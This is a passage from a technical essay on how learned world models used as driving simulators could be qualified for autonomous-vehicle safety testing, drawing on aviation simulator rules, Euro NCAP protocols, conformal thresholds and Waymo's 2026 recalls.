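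Hansen and Wang use a related check that doesn't require searching the training data. They turn the model's prediction into an image, convert the image back into the model's internal code, and measure how much the code has changed. The change tends to be larger when the content is unfamiliar, and it also correlated with the error at about 0.80.

In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to estimate which parts of each generated frame are probably wrong. On robot videos, the network's confidence was well calibrated on average but correlated only weakly with error (−0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another). They also collected 50 robot trials with unfamiliar lighting, objects and backgrounds, and show examples in which the network marked the faulty areas. However, they acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee holds only within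 the training distribution, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar situations where a safety test needs it most.

### Setting the threshold

Any of these signals needs a threshold above which the simulator stops. Conformal prediction can set this threshold without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

Suppose a developer keeps 19 ordinary recorded drives out of training. Engineers replay each one in the world model, rank the disagreement scores from smallest to largest, and set the threshold at the 18th, say 0.42. If the next drive is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19. It exceeds 0.42 only if it comes 19th or 20th, so the chance of a refusal is 2/20, or 10%.

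The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 20 drives would not change the joint probability of their scores. An emergency swerve by the driving software is not exchangeable with 19 drives by careful humans. Even when the assumption holds, the 10% is only the rate of false alarms on ordinary drives. If the world model simulates a swerve wrongly and the disagreement score is 0.30, the test goes ahead without violating the method's guarantee.

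Limiting how often a detector misses failures requires examples of failure. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor calibrated on 50 unsafe simulated flights at a time. Over 500 test flights, the share of dangers it missed stayed below the promised limit. A world model's developer could similarly collect rollouts that track tests have shown to be wrong. If the detector caught all of 59 such rollouts, its miss rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence, though only for faults of that kind.

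Robotics researchers have had some success with conformal thresholds. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a detector for a robot that reads industrial gauges separated successes, failures and unfamiliar cases with over 90% accuracy. The paper leaves open what to do when test conditions drift from the calibration data. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) treats its error rate as approximate because its method omits a correction needed to guarantee that rate.

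None of these studies measures how often a detector misses a faulty rollout from a driving world model. Oefinger and colleagues say that reliable general methods for this don't yet exist, and nothing published since seems to have changed that. For now, an authority should treat a detector as a useful filter, not as proof that the runs it passes are sound.

### What a refusal costs

In pilot training, an instructor can watch a display of the validation envelope and disregard what happens outside it. Nobody can watch thousands of simulated drives, so the simulator would have to stop by itself. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that does this when training robot controllers. It ends a simulated run once five predictions differ by more than a fixed amount. The shortened run is still useful for training, but a safety test cut short this way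 has no verdict because the outcome of the drive is unknown.

Refusals would also fall mostly on the tests that matter. Suppose the simulator refuses 45 of 900 routine tests and 70 of 100 emergencies. It still gives verdicts in 88.5% of all tests, but in only 30 of the emergencies. If the software passes all 30, its crash rate in emergencies could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If it had passed all 100, the limit would have been 3%. The true limit is probably higher than 9.5%, because the 30 are likely to be the mildest emergencies.

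Dropping the refused runs would even favour reckless software, because a version that swerves violently leaves the envelope more often and so has more of its worst runs excluded. The developer should report refusals for each type of test, count them as untested, and test the important ones on a track.

The assessor must also set the threshold before the tests begin. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, notes that a badly chosen threshold produces either too many false alarms or missed detections. A developer under pressure to show high coverage would have reason to prefer missed detections.

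### Whose failure was it?

When a simulated car hits a cyclist inside the envelope, engineers still need to know whether the driving software or the world model caused the collision. They can first rerun the software on the saved frames to see whether it makes the same decision. Then they can check whether the generated car followed its commands and whether the cyclist moved in a physically possible way. If the cyclist jumped two metres between frames, the world model is at fault.

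If the video looks normal, the engineers can rebuild the scene in an engineered simulator and stage it on a track with a foam cyclist.

| Second simulator | Track | Most likely cause of the original collision |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Collision | The driving software |
| No collision | No collision | The world model |
| No collision | Collision | The driving software, with a fault in the second simulator hiding it |
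| Collision | No collision | A fault common to both simulators, or a track test that differs from the scene |

Sometimes the world model and the driving software are both at fault. Suppose a generated cyclist vanishes for three tenths of a second and the software immediately accelerates into the gap. The engineers should fix the world model because real cyclists don't vanish, and the software because a lamp post can briefly hide a real cyclist.

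Engineers naturally investigate collisions, but a false pass gives them no reason to investigate, so they should also repeat a random sample of the passes. Oefinger and colleagues add that any method of assigning blame needs checking against real failures, such as records of test drivers taking over, and that these are scarce.

### Which changes should trigger retesting?

Retraining a world model may change all of its behaviour, so Part 60's approach of retesting what a modification affects would rule out few tests. Some other changes put less of the evidence in doubt.

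| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any behaviour may have changed | All comparisons with reality |
| New training data | The gaps have moved, and test drives may have entered the training set | All comparisons, on drives the developer has not used, and the refusal threshold |
| A faster sampler | Small errors in each frame may add up differently | Long rollouts and repeated runs |
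| New cameras or lidar | The generated readings may not match the new equipment | Sensor checks and paired tests |
| A new driving system | It takes different actions and may rely on different details in the images | Paired tests and the refusal threshold |

A new driving system should require requalification even if the simulator hasn't changed. An airline doesn't requalify its flight simulator for each new pilot, but pilots resemble one another far more than driving systems do. Faster samplers are also a practical concern, since Waymo runs long scenes on a more efficient variant of its World Model.

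Singh's experiments show that a small change to a network can make its longer forecasts much worse. With 30% of its weights removed, the network kept 90% of its advantage over a trivial forecast one step ahead, but only 39% after two seconds. A developer who checked only one-step forecasts would have approved the smaller network.

Retraining can make a learned simulator worse for training controllers even as its predictions improve. Controllers that learned to walk inside the original simulator could also walk in a separate physics simulator. After 20 more training steps on new data, the learned simulator no longer produced controllers that could. Singh tested 18 retrained copies, and all predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced controllers that failed. The study covered one robot and used simulated data, and training a controller inside a simulator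 is probably more demanding than testing a finished one. Even so, better accuracy is not a good enough reason to skip retesting a new version.

Running a known, working controller inside each simulator did rank them well in a secondary test. Developers of driving simulators could do the same with an old release of their driving software that has a well-established road record.

Retesting also requires the rest of the set-up to stay the same. In *2.7 Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai describe testing a self-driving golf cart in a simulator whose timing changed from run to run. When they reran a test on changed software, they couldn't assume that only the software had changed.

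A developer who keeps submitting new versions to a fixed set of regression tests (tests that engineers repeat after every change) becomes more likely to pass by luck. Suppose the tolerance is an average error of 1.8 metres, and every version the developer trains has a true average error of 2.0 metres. With a standard error of 0.15 metres, a single version has about a 9% chance of passing. If the results were independent, a developer who trained 20 versions would have an 85% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance would be lower because all the versions are tested on the same drives, but each extra attempt would still raise it.

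Test data can also leak into training by accident. Singh found that the robot simulator's published data file joined ten recordings without marking where each one ended. As a result, 3.5% of the training examples ran from the end of one recording into the start of the next, which could have carried test data into the training set. An authority could keep the fixed set to spot changes and base its decision on a second set that the developer never sees. It could replace part of that second set each time.

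### When the simulator and the driver share an origin

Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic are all based on one model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo first adapts it into a separate "teacher" for each of the three. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so engineers train smaller "student" models to imitate them. The Simulator and Critic then help train the Driver by reinforcement learning, in which the Driver tries out behaviour and receives rewards or penalties. The Simulator also tests the resulting fixes.

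There is a good case for sharing a foundation model, because improving it can benefit all three systems and, according to Waymo, small models learn more efficiently from a powerful teacher. Sharing may also produce a better simulator. A company that built a separate one for independence, but with less data and a weaker network, could easily get more wrong verdicts.

A simulator can miss failures if it has the same gaps as the driving software it tests. If the training recordings contain very few mobility scooters, the simulator may generate scooters that move like pedestrians, and the driving software may predict the same movement. The software would then pass every simulated test with a scooter but mispredict how a real one moves. Suppose the software and the simulator each get 1% of situations wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in one situation out of 10,000. If their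 errors come from the same gaps, both could be wrong in one out of 100.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." The worry is sensible, but the Critic is unlikely to catch errors that it shares with the Driver. Waymo's onboard safety layer doesn't help either, because it checks the Driver's plans, not the simulated traffic.

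The newer Waymo World Model may share less with the Driver, because its base model, Genie 3, learned from much more than the fleet's recordings. Waymo does not explain in its announcements how the World Model relates to the Foundation Model. An assessor would need to ask which data and weights the simulator and the driving software share.

The assessor could let the developer share models freely during development, then require evidence from recordings that neither system has trained on, from track tests, and from a simulator with a different origin.

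### Software that learns the simulator's faults

Training the driving software inside the world model creates a further problem, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well there. Suppose version A of the software crashes in 1% of real tests and version B, which cuts in front of other cars, crashes in 3%. In the world model, drivers behind always brake in time, so B crashes in 0.5% of simulated tests. If A still crashes in 1%, training will favour B.

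*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Write J(A) for the average score of behaviour A. A world model is exploitable if there are two behaviours for which

J_real(A) > J_real(B), but J_model(B) > J_model(A).

The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the software can choose from a large, continuous range of behaviours. Unless a world model scores every behaviour the same, it either ranks them all exactly as they rank in reality or reverses at least one pair. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the reversed pair, or that the difference will be large enough to matter. The paper also derives a run length within which any reversal stays below a chosen size, which is another reason to keep simulated tests short.

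In a driving example from *Beyond Simulation* (2025), a simulator fault rewards software for not stopping at junctions when the software's goal is to avoid collisions. In Singh's audit, every learned simulator trained from scratch produced controllers that fell over or stood still in the separate physics simulator. Yet one of these simulators had predicted the physics simulator's next step more accurately than the published model whose controllers could walk.

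Developers can make a world model harder to exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train the simulator against an opponent that looks for behaviour the simulator predicts badly. On standard control tasks, this reduced the simulator's errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. That still leaves plenty of error to exploit, so software that has trained in a world model should also have to pass its safety tests outside that model.

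### Replaying the failures of 2026

Real failures offer a check that doesn't depend on the developer's imagination. Waymo made two recalls in 2026 that show how this could work.

The first was the flooded-road recall in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected potentially impassable water and slowed down, but drove on.

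The second covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The report says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

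Neither report mentions simulation, so they give no evidence about whether Waymo had simulated such roads or what it found. But an assessor could use events like these to test a world model:

1. Replay the event with the software that was driving at the time and see whether the car makes the mistake again.
2. Check that it does so for the same reason. In the flood, the software has to detect the water and still drive on. If the generated water is so faint that the software never detects it, the simulator has reproduced the right result from the wrong cause.
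3. Run the corrected software in the same scene, then vary the speed, the spacing of the cones, the signs and the surrounding traffic.
4. Rerun the other tests to see whether the correction has made something else worse.

DoNews reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan found a "seesaw effect", in which training makes driving software safer in some situations and less safe in others. DoNews also describes World Engine, a research system that rebuilds dangerous moments from real driving logs and generates variations on them for testing and further training. Developers cannot use a failure and its variations as an independent test after training on them, so they should set some aside before training.

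If a world model reproduced all 13 construction-zone events, testers could be 95% confident that it would reproduce at least 79% of such failures, provided that the events were independent. They probably weren't, because five happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Counting each cluster as one event leaves three events and lowers the 79% to 37%.

The problem would be more serious if a world model failed to reproduce them, because every earlier pass in a construction zone would be in doubt. The authority should then suspend the approval for that use until the developer finds the cause, but it needn't suspend the rest. Waymo restricted its own cars in a similar way on the day of the flood, when it stopped them from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a permanent fix. Complete withdrawal would make sense if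 the developer had changed the model without retesting it, or if the refusal system had let through faults that could affect any test.

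## What would a qualification file for one world model contain?

The file would contain a narrow claim about what testers may use the simulator for, the measurements behind that claim, and rules for when to stop relying on it. The file outlined here is an illustration, not an existing standard. It covers only whether a particular automated car, travelling at up to 50 km/h on a dry urban road in daylight, avoids a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

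The closest existing procedure comes from consumer safety ratings. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, lets a manufacturer use simulation to predict how its car will do in crash-avoidance tests. The manufacturer describes the simulator in a dossier and compares simulated results with its own track tests. Euro NCAP then runs a random selection of the predicted tests on a track and compares the results with the simulated ones. If fewer than 75% of the tests in a group of scenarios meet the criteria, Euro NCAP doesn't accept the simulator for that group.

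A world model would need more than this, because images are the main thing it adds and the protocol lets manufacturers assume "perfect perception". The simulated sensors register every object in their idealised field of view with certainty, so the comparison covers how the car brakes but not how well it detects objects. The manufacturer's own comparison also includes a child hidden by parked vehicles, but only "for monitoring purposes".

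### The claim and its limits

The developer might write: "Testers may use version 7 of the world model to judge whether car C, running software release S, stops before reaching one pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van and follows a set path." The approval would not cover swerving, pedestrians who jump back, or injury severity, because there is little reference data for any of them.

Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues (2022) had already tied approval to a use in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*. They based a qualification procedure on the operational design domain and the purpose of the test, and checked their approach against track tests in Canada. Anctil and Khastgir later led the work on ISO/PAS 34506.

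The claim is easier to support if the world model does as little as possible. In this file, a conventional vehicle model calculates the car's motion, a script moves the pedestrian, and the world model generates only the camera images and lidar readings. Testers therefore don't have to estimate the car's position from the video.

The developer could borrow limits for the permitted conditions from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). It requires a dry surface with a peak braking coefficient (a measure of grip) of at least 0.9, daylight above 2,000 lux, and no driving towards or away from direct sun. These limits are stricter than "daylight, on a dry road", but anyone can measure them.

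The file also needs a maximum rollout length. A car at 50 km/h takes about 3 seconds to stop after the pedestrian appears, so the model has to generate 4 seconds of accurate video, including one second of approach. Epona, the better of the two models that Oefinger and colleagues tested, stayed within their lenient error limit for only 3.2 seconds. The driving software must also receive each frame as the model produces it. If frames arrived in half-second batches, as in *Beyond the Benchmark*, the car could travel 7 metres before the software received one showing the pedestrian.

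### Reference data

Track tests can supply much of the reference data. In Euro NCAP's hidden-child test, a dummy moves at 5 km/h from behind parked vehicles into the path of a car travelling at 10 to 60 km/h. Without braking, the car would hit the dummy 25%, 50% or 75% of the way across the car's front. The laboratory records positions to within 3 cm, at least 100 times a second. The test places a smaller vehicle next to the child's path and a larger one behind it, so the developer would have to substitute a van. This is practical, since WardsAuto describes a demonstration at Ford's Belgian proving ground with a child dummy hidden behind a Ford Transit.

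Five speeds up to 50 km/h and three impact points make 15 combinations, so ten runs of each would take 150 track runs. The developer should also vary the layout. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes some ready-made changes, such as starting the pedestrian closer to the road or parking a dark SUV just beyond the pedestrian's path.

The track protocol excludes other objects that might disturb the sensors, so these tests provide little evidence about cluttered streets. The developer also needs held-out drives in which people emerged from behind parked vehicles.

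Such recordings are more useful here than for simulating a swerve. The software detects the pedestrian before it reacts, so up to detection the recording shows what the software would have seen if it had been driving the same way. Ordinary driving can therefore show whether generated images lead to detection at the right time, even if the human driver then acted differently than the software would.

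### Four kinds of test

The braking test compares the vehicle model with the real car on the track, including the delay before the brakes engage. Engineers can also add a 0.1-second delay to the driving software and check that the simulated car needs 1.4 metres more to stop from 50 km/h.

Engineers measure whether the generated pedestrian walks as scripted. A small error in speed adds up as the pedestrian keeps walking. Someone who should walk at 5 km/h but moves at 5.5 km/h is nearly 0.3 metres further across the road after 2 seconds, which may be enough for the corner of the car to miss them.

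The sensor tests compare blur, noise and lidar readings with those from the real equipment, and check that the camera and lidar show the pedestrian in the same place. They should also cover partial views of the pedestrian, because a real camera may catch feet under the van or a head through its windows. A generated van that hides both would make the software seem slower to detect the pedestrian than it is.

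The most important test concerns the moment of first detection:

1. Engineers record a track run and log when the driving software first reports a pedestrian.
2. They start the world model from frames recorded before the pedestrian appeared, and give it the car's measured motion and the pedestrian's measured path.
3. They feed the generated frames to the same software and note when it first reports the pedestrian.
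4. They repeat this with the held-out drives.

They should also record when the pedestrian first becomes visible, which they can calculate from the positions of the camera, van and pedestrian. Otherwise, a model that reveals pedestrians too early but draws them too faintly could pass because the two errors cancel out.

Errors in the van's outline matter a great deal because the car is moving ten times as fast as the pedestrian. If the model draws the van's edge 20 cm too far from the road, the pedestrian comes into view 0.14 seconds early and the car gains 2 metres in which to stop.

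### Working the detection tolerance backwards

The original text of the European Commission's 2022 regulation provides a simple braking model for emergencies. The car takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 to reach full braking, then slows by 6 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the distance needed after detection is

13.89 × (0.1 + 0.3/2) + 13.89² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19.5 metres.

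Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead and freezes in the car's path. With real images, the software detects the pedestrian after 0.45 seconds. With generated images, the pedestrian appears slightly too soon and the software detects them 0.1 seconds earlier.

| | Distance before detection | Distance to stop | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 6.3 m | 19.5 m | 25.8 m | Collision at about 11 km/h |
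| World model | 4.9 m | 19.5 m | 24.4 m | Stops 0.6 m short |

An error of a tenth of a second has turned a collision into a pass. To find an acceptable error, the assessor can start from the verdict. Say the file accepts a pass only if the simulated car stops at least 1 metre short. All the errors that favour the car must then add up to less than 1 metre. If the assessor reserves half of that for braking and everything else, detection may be early by at most

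0.5 / 13.9 ≈ 0.036 seconds,

or about one frame of a camera that records 30 frames a second. At 30 km/h, the same half metre allows 0.06 seconds. The other half metre requires the simulated deceleration to be right to within about 3%, even if nothing else goes wrong.

Fixed tolerances are too loose for near misses. This method keeps the tolerance fixed but does not accept a simulated pass when the car stops less than 1 metre short, and those cases are tested on the track instead. Detection that happens later in the simulator than in reality is less dangerous, because it makes the software look worse than it is, so its limit could be looser, perhaps 0.1 seconds.

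Euro NCAP's provisional limit for crossing scenarios is far looser. Automatic braking in the simulator may begin up to 0.25 seconds earlier or later than on the track, which is 3.5 metres at 50 km/h. The protocol also limits the error in impact speed to 1 metre per second, which would reveal much of the timing error whenever the real car hits the dummy. But if the car stops in time both on the track and in the simulator, both impact speeds are zero, and for crossing scenarios the protocol doesn't limit the difference between the remaining gaps. A simulator that brakes 0.25 seconds too early could pass all those comparisons, then show a safe stop where the real car would hit someone at about 23 km/h. The file should also compare the gaps.

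The right tolerance also depends on the claim. For a hidden pedestrian, the European Commission's 2022 text requires the car only to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact, not to avoid the collision. If the car detects the pedestrian 0.1 seconds too early in the simulator, a real reduction of 17 km/h could look like 20 km/h, so a simulator used to check this rule needs a safety margin in speed, not distance.

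### Repeats and expert review

A world model's output varies between runs, so the tolerance has to apply to sets of runs. Suppose the detection time has a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds on the track and 0.05 seconds in the simulator. With 10 track runs and 200 generated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in averages is about ±0.02 seconds. If detections in the simulator were 0.01 seconds early on average, the assessor could still confirm that the difference is within the tolerance of 0.036 seconds. With only three track runs, the interval would be about ±0.05 seconds, so even a perfect model would fail. The assessor would set a separate limit on unusually early detections.

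Euro NCAP allows a manufacturer to rerun a simulation if the results don't match those from the track. This makes sense if the manufacturer has found a mistake in the set-up. But a second attempt with a world model can succeed just because the random numbers are different, so the developer should have to explain the failure before trying again.

An expert review would replace the pilot's evaluation. Engineers who know the driving software could compare what it detected in real and generated runs without being told which were which. People who study pedestrians could look for movements no person would make. The reviewers should not work for the developer, and the file should record their names and objections. The FAA similarly requires an airline to note any exceptions to its pilot's approval and to name the pilot on request.

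### Refusals and loss of approval

The simulator would stop without a verdict if the car exceeded 50 km/h, left its straight path by more than, say, 0.3 metres, or was still moving after 4 seconds of generated video. It would also stop if a second person appeared or if the detector for unfamiliar scenes exceeded its threshold. The stopped runs would count as untested cases, and the assessor would fix the stopping rules in advance. Euro NCAP has a related safeguard that bars manufacturers from using simulation for only part of a range of tests.

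Some faults will get past the automatic rules. The FAA requires every instructor who finds a fault in a flight simulator to write it in a log kept with the device. Testers could do the same whenever a generated pedestrian flickers or the van changes shape.

The changes that trigger retesting, such as new weights or a new release of the driving software, would suspend the approval until the developer repeated the relevant tests. A real collision of this kind that the simulator could not reproduce would also suspend the approval. The developer should have to report such a collision promptly, as an airline must tell the FAA when it learns of new aircraft data that may affect its simulator.

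### How much of the file exists?

| Aviation item | Counterpart for the hidden pedestrian | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Qualification for one aircraft and listed tasks | Claim for one car, one software release and one event | Partial: vehicle rules require a stated scope, but not one this narrow |
| Flight-test data | Track runs with a dummy and parked vehicles | Exists: Euro NCAP has a detailed method |
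| Further data from other sources | Held-out drives with real pedestrians | Partial: developers have recordings, but there is no agreed set |
| Tests of performance and handling | Braking response | Exists |
| No close equivalent | Pedestrian follows the scripted path | Partial: methods exist, but not an agreed test |
| Tests of the view and sound | Camera and lidar output | Partial: little published evidence that generated camera and lidar data agree |
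| Test of delay after a control input | Moment of first detection | Missing: Euro NCAP assumes perfect perception |
| Table of tolerances | Limits derived from the verdict | Partial: Euro NCAP's limits are provisional and too loose for this claim |
| Repeatability checks | Limits on the average and spread of many runs | Partial: the statistics exist, but not agreed limits |
| Evaluation by a pilot | Review of the software's detections and the pedestrian's movement | Missing |
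| Display of the validation envelope | Automatic refusal | Partial: detectors exist, but nobody has published how often they miss faulty driving rollouts |
| Inspections by the authority | Randomly chosen track tests | Exists: Euro NCAP does this |
| Retesting after changes and automatic loss | Events that suspend approval | Missing as a specific rule for world models |

The existing parts of the file mostly concern the car and the track. The most serious gap is the lack of a test of first detection, but it is also one of the easier gaps to fill, because developers already have the recordings, the driving software and the means to compare detection times.

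### Three grades of approval

How much of the file testers need depends on how they use the world model. The lowest grade would let them use it to find faults in the driving software. They would repeat each simulated collision on a track or in another simulator before blaming the software, so a false alarm would only waste time. The developer would have to show that a useful share of the collisions would also happen outside the world model. A simulated pass would not count as evidence that the software is safe.

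The middle grade would allow comparisons between versions of the software, which require only that the simulator rank them correctly. The developer would run several versions on the track and in the simulator, including an older release that is worse at recognising pedestrians. A version made worse only by an artificial delay would be too easy to rank, because it would not test the images. The approval should also state the smallest difference that the simulator can reliably detect. A simulator that can distinguish versions whose detection times differ by 0.2 seconds may be unable to rank two that differ by 0.02 seconds.

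Results from a simulator with the highest grade could support a safety claim. This grade would require the whole file, and the developer would also have to measure how often a car passes in the simulator but collides in reality. Engineers could stage 59 collisions with dummies, choosing narrow ones because collisions that no car could avoid would be too easy to reproduce. If the car passed in none of the simulated versions, the rate of false passes for collisions of that kind would be below 5%, with 95% confidence. Even at this grade, simulation would only supplement track tests, perhaps through the methods for combining real and simulated results. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, approval tests may not rely solely on simulation, and the authority must carry out or witness a test with a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h.

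Grades also make it easier to respond to problems. A retrained model could drop to the lowest grade while the developer repeats the tests. The FAA can permanently lower a flight simulator's level at the airline's request without a new initial evaluation. When a manufacturer's simulator fails its comparison, Euro NCAP treats the predictions as unsupported claims and scores them more strictly.

### Would approval for each use cost too much?

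An automated car has to handle hundreds of kinds of event, and this file covers one. Its 209 runs (150 track runs and 59 staged collisions) would take about two weeks at 20 runs a day. Forty such files would take well over a year on one track, and the developer might release new software several times before they were finished. It is also unclear why anyone would test the car 209 times to qualify a simulator when those runs already show how well the car avoids the dummy.

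The track runs cover only a few vans and dummies on bare tarmac. A qualified simulator could show the same event on a thousand streets, with different vans, clothes and backgrounds. This is worth the expense only if the held-out drives show that detection times remain accurate on such streets. Otherwise, the developer would do better to spend the money on more track tests.

Requalifying a retrained world model would take much less work than the first approval. The track recordings remain valid, and repeating 200 runs of each of the 15 combinations means generating only about 3.3 hours of video. A new release of the driving software takes more work, because it may brake differently and needs new track runs. Some of those runs would be necessary anyway, since the UN's global technical regulation requires track and road tests alongside virtual ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

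Developers could also reuse evidence from one use in another. If an airline wants to use its simulator for an additional purpose, the FAA decides which parts of the original evaluation the airline has to repeat. A file for a cyclist emerging from behind the same van could reuse the braking tests and much of the sensor evidence, and add tests of how the cyclist moves and when the software detects the cyclist.

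Euro NCAP saves more work by accepting simulators for whole groups of scenarios, but grouping can hide a serious weakness. Its crossing group includes cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians. Based on the numbers in the Euro NCAP track protocol, a manufacturer that simulated the whole group could face 59 random tests in the standard and extended ranges, 10 of them with the hidden child. The simulator could fail all 10 and still meet the 75% requirement if it did well in the rest. Grouping is reasonable for evidence about brakes, which work the same way in every scenario, but each use of the simulator needs its own limit on false passes.

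The cost objection is therefore a good reason to reserve the highest grade for a few important uses and to start with events that engineers can stage safely on a track. But it is a weak reason to approve a world model for "urban driving" based on a few well-tested events, because the other events would then be tested on public roads, at the risk of other road users.
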